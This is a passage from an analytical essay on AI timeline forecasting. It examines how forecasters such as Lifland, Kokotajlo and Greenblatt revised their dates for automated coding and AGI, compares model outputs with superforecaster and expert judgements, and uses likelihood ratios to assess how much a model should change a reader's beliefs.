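He mainly wanted to allow for limitations and mistakes that nobody had found yet. His median for the superhuman coder had been 2030 when the AI 2027 model's output was December 2028, and he now thought 2030 looked more accurate. He made a smaller allowance this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. His other main reason was that the model assumes training data improve in step with algorithms, whereas he thought a shortage of good data could cause a further delay.

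The evidence for Lifland's first reason was weaker than it sounds. No superhuman coder had arrived by December 2025, so he did not know the true date and was judging his old forecast against his new one. He had learned that errors in the old model made its dates too early, which is a reason to be cautious about the next model.

For AGI, he adjusted the model's output in the opposite direction. In January 2026 his median was January 2035, about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model omits AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Together, the two adjustments shorten the median time between the automated coder and AGI from roughly five and a half years in the model to about two and a half in his forecast.

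### Kokotajlo's clash with the model

Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the range around it. He gave a 9% chance of extreme developments by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. He wrote that the output clashed with his intuition, that his intuition was probably wrong, and that he was "mostly just going with what the model says".

This is some of the clearest evidence that the model influenced a belief, because people rarely choose inputs to get an answer that feels wrong to them. But his intuition and the model mainly disagreed only about the chance of much later dates. His intuition was that the automated coder could not be more than five years away, that is, by the end of 2030, and with his inputs the model's median was late 2029. In a reply on the AI Futures Project blog, he put his own shift between the old model and the new at about two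 years, from 2027 to 2029.

He considered several other arguments but left his median unchanged. Caution favoured a later date, as it had for Lifland. Extrapolating revenue suggested the early 2030s. METR's trend had been faster since 2024, but other benchmarks had sped up too, so he thought the cause was more likely to be a temporary expansion of reinforcement learning than superexponential growth. He also had private information that favoured earlier dates. He planned to revisit the question within a few months and expected to move his median somewhat earlier. Strictly, a forecaster who expects new information to move a forecast earlier or later should already have moved it by the expected amount.

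### The January 2026 clarification

Newspapers reported the new model as a large retreat from a prediction of AGI in 2027. Besides confusing modes with medians, several treated the date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's forecast, although the website used Lifland's inputs by default and stated this. The AI Futures Project changed the default to Kokotajlo's inputs and published a history of both men's AGI medians. These are the changes from the publication of AI 2027 onwards:

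| Date | Forecaster | New AGI median | Reason or circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | 2031 | Both versions of the AI 2027 model gave early dates |
| July 2025 | Lifland | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and signs that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | End of 2029 | A conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2030 | Events running slower than the AI 2027 story |
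| November 2025 | Lifland | 2035 | Early results from the AI Futures Model |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | December 2030 | Published with the new model's results |
| January 2026 | Lifland | January 2035 | The new model's output, adjusted |

Most of Lifland's changes followed his models, but Kokotajlo's record is harder to interpret. He credited the new model with moving his forecast later, but his median had already moved from 2028, when AI 2027 came out, to the end of 2029 in August, after a conversation, and to 2030 in November. Lifland had seen early results by then, so Kokotajlo may have been responding to them as well. His forecast moved by less than three years in total, and only part of that can be due to the new model.

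### Earlier dates in April 2026

Three months after launching the model, both forecasters shortened their timelines. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier.

Much of this came from METR's data. The group switched to METR's enlarged set of tasks, added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and revised its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). The revision followed METR's own measurement of the doubling time for systems released since 2023, which had shortened by a similar amount, though partly because of the new tasks.

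Kokotajlo also changed the model based on his own judgment, cutting the horizon he required from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. No measurement determines this threshold, and the update does not list what Opus 4.6 had done to justify the cut.

The update does not separate the effects of these changes, but a rough calculation can. It starts from the 70-minute horizon of Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and borrows the 10% shortening per doubling from the AI 2027 model:

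| First doubling | Horizon required | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | June 2029 |
| 4 months | 3 years | July 2028 |
| 4 months | 1 year | May 2028 |

The faster doubling time brings the date forward by 11 months, and the lower threshold brings it forward by two more. If growth is exponential, the faster doubling time accounts for about 18 months and the lower threshold for about six. So the lower threshold accounts for roughly a seventh to a quarter of the total. Lifland's forecast supports this, since it moved by a similar amount and the update reports no change in his threshold.

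Kokotajlo may have counted Opus 4.6 twice, because its measured horizon had already helped to shorten the doubling time. But the changes to the doubling time and the threshold can be separate. The doubling time describes how fast horizons grow, while the threshold depends on how much useful work an AI can do at a given horizon. If an AI with a 70-minute horizon is more useful than expected, that is a reason to lower the threshold. Readers without access to the impression behind that change can test it only by trying both thresholds, which give nearly the same date.

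The move was also consistent with what Kokotajlo had said in advance. In December he wrote that he would move his forecast earlier if benchmark trends kept their pace, though he thought it more likely than not that they would slow within a year or two. He also said that revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would point to earlier dates, and growth of twofold or less to later ones. By April the benchmark trends had not slowed, and Anthropic's revenue was still growing about tenfold a year. He had not said in advance, however, that an impressive new system would lower the threshold.

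The update also gives two weaker reasons. First, events were moving at about 65% of the speed of the AI 2027 story, which would put the automated coder in 2028. Second, some researchers at AI companies still expected automated research even sooner than the forecasters did. The group gave these researchers' opinions only a little weight because many others disagreed.

### Uplift and revenue

By August 2026, the group no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone. It was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people who disagreed about superexponential growth got very different dates from the same data. The August update by Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to set the effective compute that an automated coder requires.

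The preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The AI Futures Model already calculated uplift from the share of coding tasks that AI can do. In the new version, the forecasters enter the present uplift and its growth rate, and the model calculates how much effective compute AI needs before it can do all the tasks. The forecasters no longer have to choose a threshold in years of work. The date also depends less on whether growth is superexponential, because the present uplift is only a few doublings away from what an automated coder would provide.

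The other method relates a leading AI company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. If progress slowed to 10 points a year, the same relation would give 4.6-fold revenue growth a year. This lets the forecasters account for slower growth in computing power or faster progress from automated research, which extrapolating revenue over time leaves out. They still adjusted the result by judgement. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they expected this to slow soon and used five- to sevenfold growth.

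The three methods gave similar dates, and the overall forecasts moved only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo started from the model's median for the automated coder and narrowed his distribution slightly because the methods agreed. He also moved it one month earlier, because the AI Futures Project now estimated that events were running at about 75% of the pace in the AI 2027 story, which implied an automated coder in mid-2027. He described this as another point of convergence, but it is only partly independent evidence, because he had helped write the story and the group had changed how it graded the predictions since its previous estimate. Lifland again set his forecast later than the model's output, for the same two reasons as in December.

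In August the forecasters changed the model because they distrusted its main input, and the new version's results largely matched what they already believed. This is some reassurance that the earlier dates did not depend on one doubtful choice about time horizons, though the three methods are not independent.

The update also changed what the group forecasts. Since August, it has forecast when milestones would arrive if AI progressed as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some forecasters had already assumed there would be none. A small change between an earlier median and a later one may therefore reflect this clarification rather than a change of mind about the technology.

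### The November reversal

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone comes after the automated coder. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given the superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

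The change came mainly from METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, which implied that AI alone was speeding up progress by 1.7x. That is five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. But the estimate is rough. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI and would not have been surprised by any overall factor from 1.3x to 3x. If the 80% is measured on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution could be anywhere from 1.2x to 2.4x.

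This estimate contradicts the assumption that delayed the date most in the December 2025 model. Two of the five added years came from expecting AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The forecasters were right to fix the bug and to include diminishing returns. But if METR is right, the corrected model was further from reality on this point than the faulty one, probably because the old errors had offset overly cautious inputs. Several of the model's inputs are guesses, so correcting the calculation did not guarantee a more accurate date.

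Lifland adds time to his forecasts to account for unknown errors. If a superhuman researcher arrives in 2027, the AI 2027 model's date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder will have been closer than the 2030 he preferred, and his adjustments since then will have moved his forecasts in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo's intuition in December 2025, that events would follow the AI 2027 story with a delay of a year or two, will also have been more accurate than the longer range he adopted out of respect for the model.

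Zvi Mowshowitz thought the new forecasts went somewhat too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, his response to the update, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He agreed that forecasters should move their forecasts earlier but argued that they should have done so months before, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how quickly their internal work was speeding up. The August forecast partly supports this complaint, since METR's later estimate suggests that Kokotajlo had discounted Anthropic's surveys of coding uplift too heavily.

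Naam doubts the forecasts for the opposite reason. He reports that the length of real research tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. His figures and METR's estimate could both be accurate, because METR was studying Anthropic rather than OpenAI. Naam says Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

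## Forecasters' judgement compared with model outputs

Lifland and Kokotajlo mostly compared their beliefs with models they had built themselves. Comparisons by forecasters who did not help build the model are different, because nobody can suspect those forecasters of tuning it to match their beliefs.

### Tournament forecasts in Cotra's model

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts on catastrophic risks and related subjects and 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments. Three questions covered quantities that Cotra's biological anchors model uses: the price of computing power, spending on the largest AI experiment, and efficiency gains in image recognition. About 30 superforecasters answered each.

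In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (2023), Rose Hadshar put the tournament forecasters' median answers into Cotra's spreadsheet. She did not change the rest of the model, including Cotra's estimate of how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, because the forecasters had not been asked about that.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 FLOP in 2024 |
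| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on that run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Computation needed halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Some of these differences come from how the questions were worded. The tournament asked for a chip's retail price, whereas Cotra assumed big companies pay two to three times less. Its question about algorithms was limited to image recognition, where she too expected faster progress than for transformative AI. But the two sides did disagree about spending. Cotra worked backwards from what a company would pay for a transformative system, while many superforecasters estimated the current cost and added a modest multiplier. The spending estimate changed the model's output more than any other input did.

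Using the superforecasters' median forecasts as inputs moved the model's median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2090. Their most aggressive plausible inputs gave about 2065, and their most conservative ones gave a date after 2100. A companion post, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), puts the median at about 2080, but the model's probabilities for 2070 and 2100 fit 2090 better.

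### Were the superforecasters consistent?

After the tournament, the institute asked participants directly about transformative AI, which it defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year. The table compares the superforecasters' answers with the model's probabilities.

| By | Model, Cotra's inputs | Model, superforecasters' inputs | Superforecasters' direct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
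| 2030 | 8% | 3% | – |
| 2050 | 46% | 20% | – |
| 2070 | – | 35% | 3.75% |
| 2100 | 78% | 60% | 3% |

For 2070, the model gives a probability nine times as high as the superforecasters' own. The definitions do not explain this, because 15% growth is a lower bar than the tenfold acceleration in Cotra's definition. The model calculates when a developer could afford the computation, and Hadshar thought the participants were unlikely to accept its assumptions. The superforecasters' answers would be consistent if they believed that training would take far more computation than Cotra estimated, or that affordable computation would rarely lead to explosive growth. If the second belief explained the whole difference, the chance of such growth, given enough computation, would be about one in nine. We cannot tell from the exercise which of these beliefs the superforecasters held, or whether they had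 thought about either.

The superforecasters' direct answers, however, contradict one another. World output must be at least as likely to grow by 15% in some year before 2100 as in some year before 2070, but their median probability was lower for 2100. This could not happen if the same people answered both questions and each answered coherently. The experts' median was also lower for 2100, at 10%, than for 2070, at 16%. Similarly, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072.

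Their forecasts also depended heavily on how the institute described the milestone. During the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In the later survey, which defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or has a comparable economic effect, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. Both figures could reflect what the superforecasters believed, since Bostrom might call a weaker system AGI and more superforecasters answered the survey than the tournament question. Still, a reader would get a very different impression of superforecasters' AI timelines in 2022 depending on which figure they used.

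A 2023 survey of AI researchers also produced very different dates for two milestones that are close in meaning. According to the AI Futures Project, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Judgements like these are a poor standard for testing a model, because a small change in wording can shift them by more than most corrections have shifted a model's date.

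### How the input forecasts fared

The superforecasters' inputs soon turned out to be too low. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of computation per dollar was already outside their 90% range for 2024. Epoch also estimated that the most expensive training run so far had cost about $60 million, while the superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was more than ten times Epoch's figure, so neither spending forecast looked accurate at that point.

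The superforecasters' growth rates have been less accurate than their starting values. Their medians imply that between 2024 and 2050, spending on the largest training run rises about 8.5-fold, to roughly $300 million, and computation becomes about 80 times cheaper. The largest run would therefore become about 700 times bigger. At the pace measured since 2020, 3.6x a year, training runs grow that much in about five years instead of 26. The superforecasters' halving time of 1.6 years for algorithms implies an improvement of 1.5x a year, which is closer than Cotra's estimate to the 3.0x that Epoch has measured.

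Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* makes the same comparison with another Epoch model. Epoch's default growth rate for spending was 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' answers implied 6% to 11%.

Forecasters' general expectations about AI still influenced their answers when they were asked for the model's inputs instead of a date. Those who expected little from AI also expected companies to spend little on it. The model calculated a date of 2090 from those answers, but that date was no better supported than the guesses about spending.

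### Epoch AI's weighting of models and judgements

Epoch AI's review of timelines as they stood around the start of 2023 covered both models and forecasters' judgements. Eight staff members rated how likely each model's assumptions were to be essentially accurate, and how likely each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated about timelines. Epoch scaled the ratings to add up to 100% within each category, then averaged them across staff.

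| Source | Median | Chance by 2050 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 2052 | 47% | 50% |
| Semi-informative priors | After 2100 | 11% | 28% |
| Phase transitions | After 2100 | 8% | 16% |
| Insights-based model | After 3000 | 8% | 3% |
| Whole brain emulation | 2064 | 25% | 3% |
| Combined models | 2089 | 27% | |
| **Judgements** | | | |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting team | 2043 | 60% | 40% |
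| Metaculus | 2039 | 63% | 23% |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 2040 | 60% | 17% |
| Karnofsky | 2060 | 44% | 12% |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2059 | 40% | 8% |
| Combined judgements | 2045 | 57% | |

Most of the models with late dates use very little information about AI itself. Davidson's semi-informative priors model treats each year of AI research since 1956 as a failed attempt. A standard formula, Laplace's rule, gives a chance of 1 in *n* + 2 that the next attempt succeeds after *n* failures, so 64 failed years imply about 1.5% for the next one. The rule also implies an even chance of success in the first year, which is absurd for AI, so Davidson used variants that start much lower. The phase transitions model uses the number of times the world economy doubled between past changes in how it produced things. The insights-based model uses a guess about what fraction of the necessary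 discoveries researchers have already made, and assumes that the rest will arrive at a steady rate.

Epoch combined the models by taking a weighted average of their probabilities, as if exactly one set of assumptions were true and the weights were each set's chance of being the true one. It combined the judgements by taking a weighted geometric mean of the odds, because each forecaster had presumably already considered many possibilities. The second method gives more influence to confident forecasts. For example, the average of 1% and 50% is about 26%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of about 9%.

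The combined distribution for the models reaches 10% probability in 2032 and 90% in 3022. The combined distribution for the judgements reaches these levels in 2025 and 2107. The medians are 44 years apart, but this gap is weak evidence about models in general, because the median of Cotra's model alone is only seven years later than that of the combined judgements. The rest of the difference comes from models whose forecasts barely depend on recent progress in AI.

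The models' combined date also depends on judgement, because people must decide how much weight to give each model. One staff member gave Cotra's model 83% of the weight and another gave it 14%. Neither changed any numbers inside the models, but applying their weights to the probabilities in the table gives a 41% chance of transformative AI by 2050 in the first case and 16% in the second.

The two categories also overlap. Cotra produced both a model and a personal forecast, Karnofsky drew on several of the models, and staff who trusted Cotra's model tended to trust her personal forecast too. Epoch could not tell whether the forecasters gave earlier dates than the models because they rejected the models or because they accepted the models' reasoning but preferred different inputs.

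Forecasters' judgements were earlier than the models' dates in Epoch's review but much later in the tournament, so models don't consistently push forecasts in one direction. Expectations have since moved towards the judgements in Epoch's table. By early 2026, Astral Codex Ten described the range of current discussion as the late 2020s to the 2040s. This is only a change in opinion, and no outcome has yet shown whether the judgements or the models in the table were more accurate.

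### Ryan Greenblatt's updates

Some influential forecasters do not publish a formal model. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, who wrote the Redwood Research forecast described earlier, gives probabilities and explains them with a few trends and short calculations. His main milestone is the full automation of AI research and development.

| Date of forecast | By the start of 2029 | By the start of 2033 |
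|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 25% | 50% |
| August 2025, after GPT-5 | 15% | 45% |
| Spring 2026 | About 26% | – |

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought there were fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year. Such progress might have brought the 50% time horizon on METR's tasks to eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. He calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Progress had sped up, but by less than he had thought possible, and perhaps only because of a single jump when OpenAI released o3.

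He based his lower probability for 2029 on several estimates. He gave AI about a 25% chance of completing month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, which would require the horizon to double every 96 days instead of the 170 he expected. Even then, he thought automating research engineering would probably take substantially more than another year, with a further gap before AI could automate the rest of the research.

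In early 2026, Greenblatt reversed the change. He wrote in a second Redwood Research post that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had exceeded his expectations, as had Opus 4.6 after them. METR's time horizon had doubled about every three and a half months during 2025 and jumped at the start of 2026. He also expected a large increase in training compute that year.

His other main evidence came from trying the systems himself. He set AI agents to work on two very large software projects whose results were easy to check, and judged that they completed between three and twelve months' worth of useful human work. On a difficult AI research task, they made only between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. He took the software results as a sign that horizons were already growing superexponentially for this kind of task, earlier than he had expected. But he also reported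 that AI systems still showed poor judgement about which ideas to pursue, and that their judgement was improving much more slowly than their other abilities.

Greenblatt roughly halved his odds for 2029 after the evidence of 2025, then roughly doubled them after the evidence of early 2026. Both changes matched METR's trend in direction, but the trend does not explain the size of the second. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's April update, a reader extended the latest trend at 80% reliability, with a doubling time of 125 days, and got month-long tasks in February 2029. This was only about six months earlier than in the August post, yet Greenblatt's median for automated research had moved about two years earlier. Part of that shift comes from a somewhat easier milestone than full automation, since his 2026 median, early 2031, is for the point when a company would rather lose all its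 human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. Most of the rest comes from his interpretation of the software experiments.

With a formal model, Greenblatt would have had to state how much weight he gave each experiment, and he could have changed one part of the forecast while holding the others fixed. His reading of the experiments would still have been a judgement. He says that his numbers are unstable, and that he moved them noticeably later within a week just by thinking more. But he does state his main assumptions clearly enough for others to dispute. In August 2025, for example, he gave a 10% to 15% chance that superexponential growth would halve the average doubling time before AI could reliably do month-long tasks, and he put Kokotajlo's figure at about 35%, so readers can see where the two disagree without a simulation.

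### The 2026 expert panel

Much later dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May. The survey's demanding definition of AGI requires a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

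The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median of 2047. The experts' 2050 date assumes that the panel agrees before 2100. With the 20% chance that it doesn't included, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Linear interpolation between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065 puts this at about 2057.

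The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which can differ from what will be true. The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with this distinction before. Critics including titotal found that its first report on the panel had misdescribed the result of a question of this type. The institute revised the report, and readers in a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP* thanked it for the revision.

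The panel's shorter-range answers are easier to check. When the survey began, the best 80% time horizon on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. The median expert also expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months means doubling every seven months, close to METR's long-run trend. Going from 3.4 to eight hours, even by the start of 2030, means doubling only about every two and a half years. A forecaster can expect such a sharp slowdown, and the one-line formula shows that the expert medians require one. At METR's long-run pace, the horizon would grow from the Mythos result to eight hours in about nine months.

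Experts in an earlier round of the panel showed the same tendency. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader pointed out that this result is less dramatic than it looks, because the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier systems had already solved three between them.

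Other forecasters have done better than the panel. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a review by Epoch AI, found that the median forecast in a separate survey was mostly accurate for benchmarks related to AI research. Half of those respondents expected human-level AI by 2030. This is some reason to trust forecasters with early dates more than the panel, but someone who accurately predicts next year's benchmark scores can still be wrong about what those scores imply about when AI will be able to do every job.

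### The record of extrapolation and intuition

The AI Futures Project gives a historical argument for using models at all. Its "best guess" is that quantitative extrapolation of trends has a better record than intuition alone. Its main examples are three people who compared the computing power of machines with that of the brain and extended the trend in hardware:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast for human-level AI |
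|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | 2010 on supercomputers, 2030 on personal computers |
| Hans Moravec | 1999 | 2040 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | 2029 |
| Shane Legg | 2001 | 50% chance by 2028 |

The group considers this record surprisingly good compared with what most people would probably have said at the time. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Kurzweil have kept their dates for about 25 years, and many forecasters have since moved towards them. Yudkowsky, by contrast, included Moravec in his invented dialogue as an early example of how the method that Cotra used had failed, since 2010 passed without human-level AI.

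The same facts can support both readings because the readings use different standards. Moravec's first date was wrong by at least 16 years, so it clearly failed as a forecast of a date. It may still have been a better guide than the belief that human-level AI was centuries away or impossible. But calling Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts successful means comparing them with today's expectations, which come partly from similar extrapolations. Moravec also used the same basic method to get dates 30 years apart, so the method did not determine the answer. People remember the extrapolations that now look good, but nobody has compiled all those made around 2000, so the share that failed is unknown.

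Kokotajlo's 2021 story "What 2026 Looks Like", which describes the development of AI year by year, is a prominent example of a successful forecast based on intuition. He says it was "basically entirely intuition-based" and cites it as a reason to trust his sense of where AI is heading. He chose the example himself, and a story containing many loose predictions is harder to grade than a predicted date. Still, he forecast well over several years without extrapolating a trend, and the AI Futures Project relies on this example in the same document that recommends extrapolation.

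The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a larger and fairer sample, though only of short-range questions. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to four AI outcomes that occurred, including a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts in the field had given them 24.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that, across all subjects, individual forecasters did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the algorithm.

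This supports the AI Futures Project's claim for short-range forecasts of measurable quantities, but less strongly than it first appears, because individuals also failed to beat an algorithm that predicted no change. Both algorithms benefited from questions about rare events that did not occur and quantities that change slowly. Forecasters also erred in the other direction on climate technology, expecting much more progress than there was. Accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with forecasters' views about long-term risks, so it cannot be used to decide whose long-range forecasts to believe.

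Very few forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive can be checked yet. Of the dates in the table, only Moravec's 2010 has passed, and it was wrong. Kurzweil's will prove right or wrong in 2029. Legg's forecast for 2028 is a probability of one-half, so neither outcome would be strong evidence for or against it. Even if AGI arrives on time for both Kurzweil and Legg, that would count as little more than one success for one method, because they used the same hardware trend and much the same comparison with the brain.

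## How much a model should change a reader's mind

Few long-range AI forecasts have reached their predicted dates, so readers cannot judge a timeline model by how often similar models have been right. They can instead ask how easily its author could have got the same result if the forecast were wrong.

### What passing a check is worth

The likelihood ratio puts that question into numbers:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the belief is true / probability of the evidence if it is false

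new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that a belief is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 30% means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 2 doubles them.

Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that an AI company will automate its coding by the end of 2028. A forecaster then runs a consistency check and finds that this date requires no implausible inputs. Assume that a true belief passes such a check 95% of the time, failing occasionally because an input is wrong. The reader's new belief depends on how often a false one would pass:

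| A false belief passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 1.06 | 31% | 18% |
| 40% of the time | 2.4 | 50% | 3% |

In the first row, readers learn almost nothing from a pass, but a failure would have halved the odds. A lenient check can therefore be worth running, because it occasionally exposes a bad forecast.

Nobody can measure these pass rates directly, but a reader can estimate them roughly by running rival dates through the same model. In the earlier example of a 1,000-fold gap, growth was so uncertain that every wait from three to ten years passed the check. If good measurements narrow the growth rate to between 3x and 4x a year, only waits of about five to six years pass under the same formula.

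Freely chosen inputs make a check easier to pass. Suppose one set of defensible inputs gives a false belief a 40% chance of passing, and the modeller can try several unrelated sets and publish whichever works. With *n* sets, a false belief passes with probability

1 − 0.6^*n*

If a false belief has a 40% chance of passing the check with one set of inputs, its chance of passing at least once is 64% with two independent sets, 78% with three and 92% with five. A true belief is almost certain to pass at least once in five tries, so a pass raises the reader's probability that the belief is true from 30% to only 32%. Real sets of inputs overlap, so the chance of a false pass grows more slowly, but each extra set still weakens the check.

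A modeller can search in this way without meaning to. Someone who re-examines inputs only when the date looks odd will tend to end up near the date they expected. Readers usually see only the final version, so they can't tell how many others were tried.

### Data, arithmetic and judgement

A published model can contain new data, a calculation of what certain assumptions imply, and its author's judgement expressed in numbers. Each gives a reader a different reason to change their mind.

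How much new data should change a reader's mind depends on what the competing views predicted. METR's measurements are strong evidence against the view that AI progress would stall in 2025. They are weak evidence for superexponential over exponential growth, because both curves fit the measurements about equally well. A later model based on the same measurements adds no new data for a reader who already follows METR.

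A calculation can change a reader's mind even if every input was public. Perfectly consistent reasoners would already have worked out everything their beliefs imply, but real people have not. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance of automated coding by 2030, and gives a set of assumptions about growth a 20% chance of being right. A model then shows her that those assumptions guarantee automated coding by 2030. If she still gives it 10% when the assumptions are wrong, her new probability is

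0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 10% = 28%

The calculation shifts her estimate by 18 percentage points, but would shift it by only 4.5 if she gave the assumptions a 5% chance. She might also decide that the result is absurd and lower her confidence in the assumptions. One commenter on titotal's critique concluded that a reader who rejected the arguments for very fast progress before seeing the AI 2027 model would still reject them afterwards. That is mostly true of readers who had already thought the arguments through, but many other readers had never worked out what follows if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

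A model author's judgement is evidence to the extent that the author has forecast well before or knows things the reader does not. A reader can get most of this evidence from the author's all-things-considered date, without looking at the model. The model's inputs mainly help to show where the author and reader disagree.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The easiest mistake is to trust an author's forecast and then count the author's model as further support for it. *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (Steele and Werndl, 2013) illustrates the error with a detective who names a rich lady as the most likely murderer because of an expensive earring and some strands of hair at the scene. Anyone who accepts the detective's conclusion and then becomes more confident in it because of the earring has counted the earring twice, since the detective already relied on it.

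Suppose a reader is 30% confident in a claim and thinks a forecaster would be twice as likely to state a particular date if the claim were true as if it were false. When the forecaster states that date, the reader's confidence should rise to 46%. If the reader then sees the same date in the forecaster's model and doubles the odds again, their confidence rises to 63%. But if the forecaster chose the model's inputs using the same judgement that produced the stated date, the reader has no reason to double the odds again, and their confidence should stay at 46%.

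Models by different people can cause the same problem when they share inputs. The correct rule for two pieces of evidence is

combined ratio = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

The second ratio must account for the first result, which the reader already knows. Suppose one model's date has a ratio of 2, and a second model by another author gives a similar date. If both models use the same growth rate, the second might give a similar date 90% of the time when the belief is true and 80% of the time when it is false. Its ratio is then only 1.125, so the two models together raise the reader's confidence in the belief from 30% to 49%, rather than to the 63% that a second ratio of 2 would give.

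Cotra's and Davidson's models underestimated the growth of effective compute in the same way. Both put transformative AI decades away, with median dates in the early 2050s and 2043 respectively, but comparing their results would not have exposed the shared error. A reader in 2023 would have learned more from one new measurement of algorithmic progress than from a third model built on the same figure.

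A second model can still be informative when it shares inputs with the first. Davidson's result is evidence about the feedback loop between AI and research, but it is not independent evidence for the inputs he took from Cotra.

### The dispute over climate-economy models

Economists have had a similar argument about integrated assessment models, which calculate how greenhouse gas emissions warm the planet and how warming reduces economic output. The US government has used them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called these models close to useless for analysing policy. He argued that modellers have so much freedom in choosing the inputs that the models "can be used to obtain almost any result one desires".

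His main example was a disagreement between two prominent economists. William Nordhaus's model implied a social cost of about $20 a ton or less, while Nicholas Stern's implied more than $200. Much of the difference came from the discount rate, which determines how much a future loss counts today:

discount rate = *δ* + *ηg*

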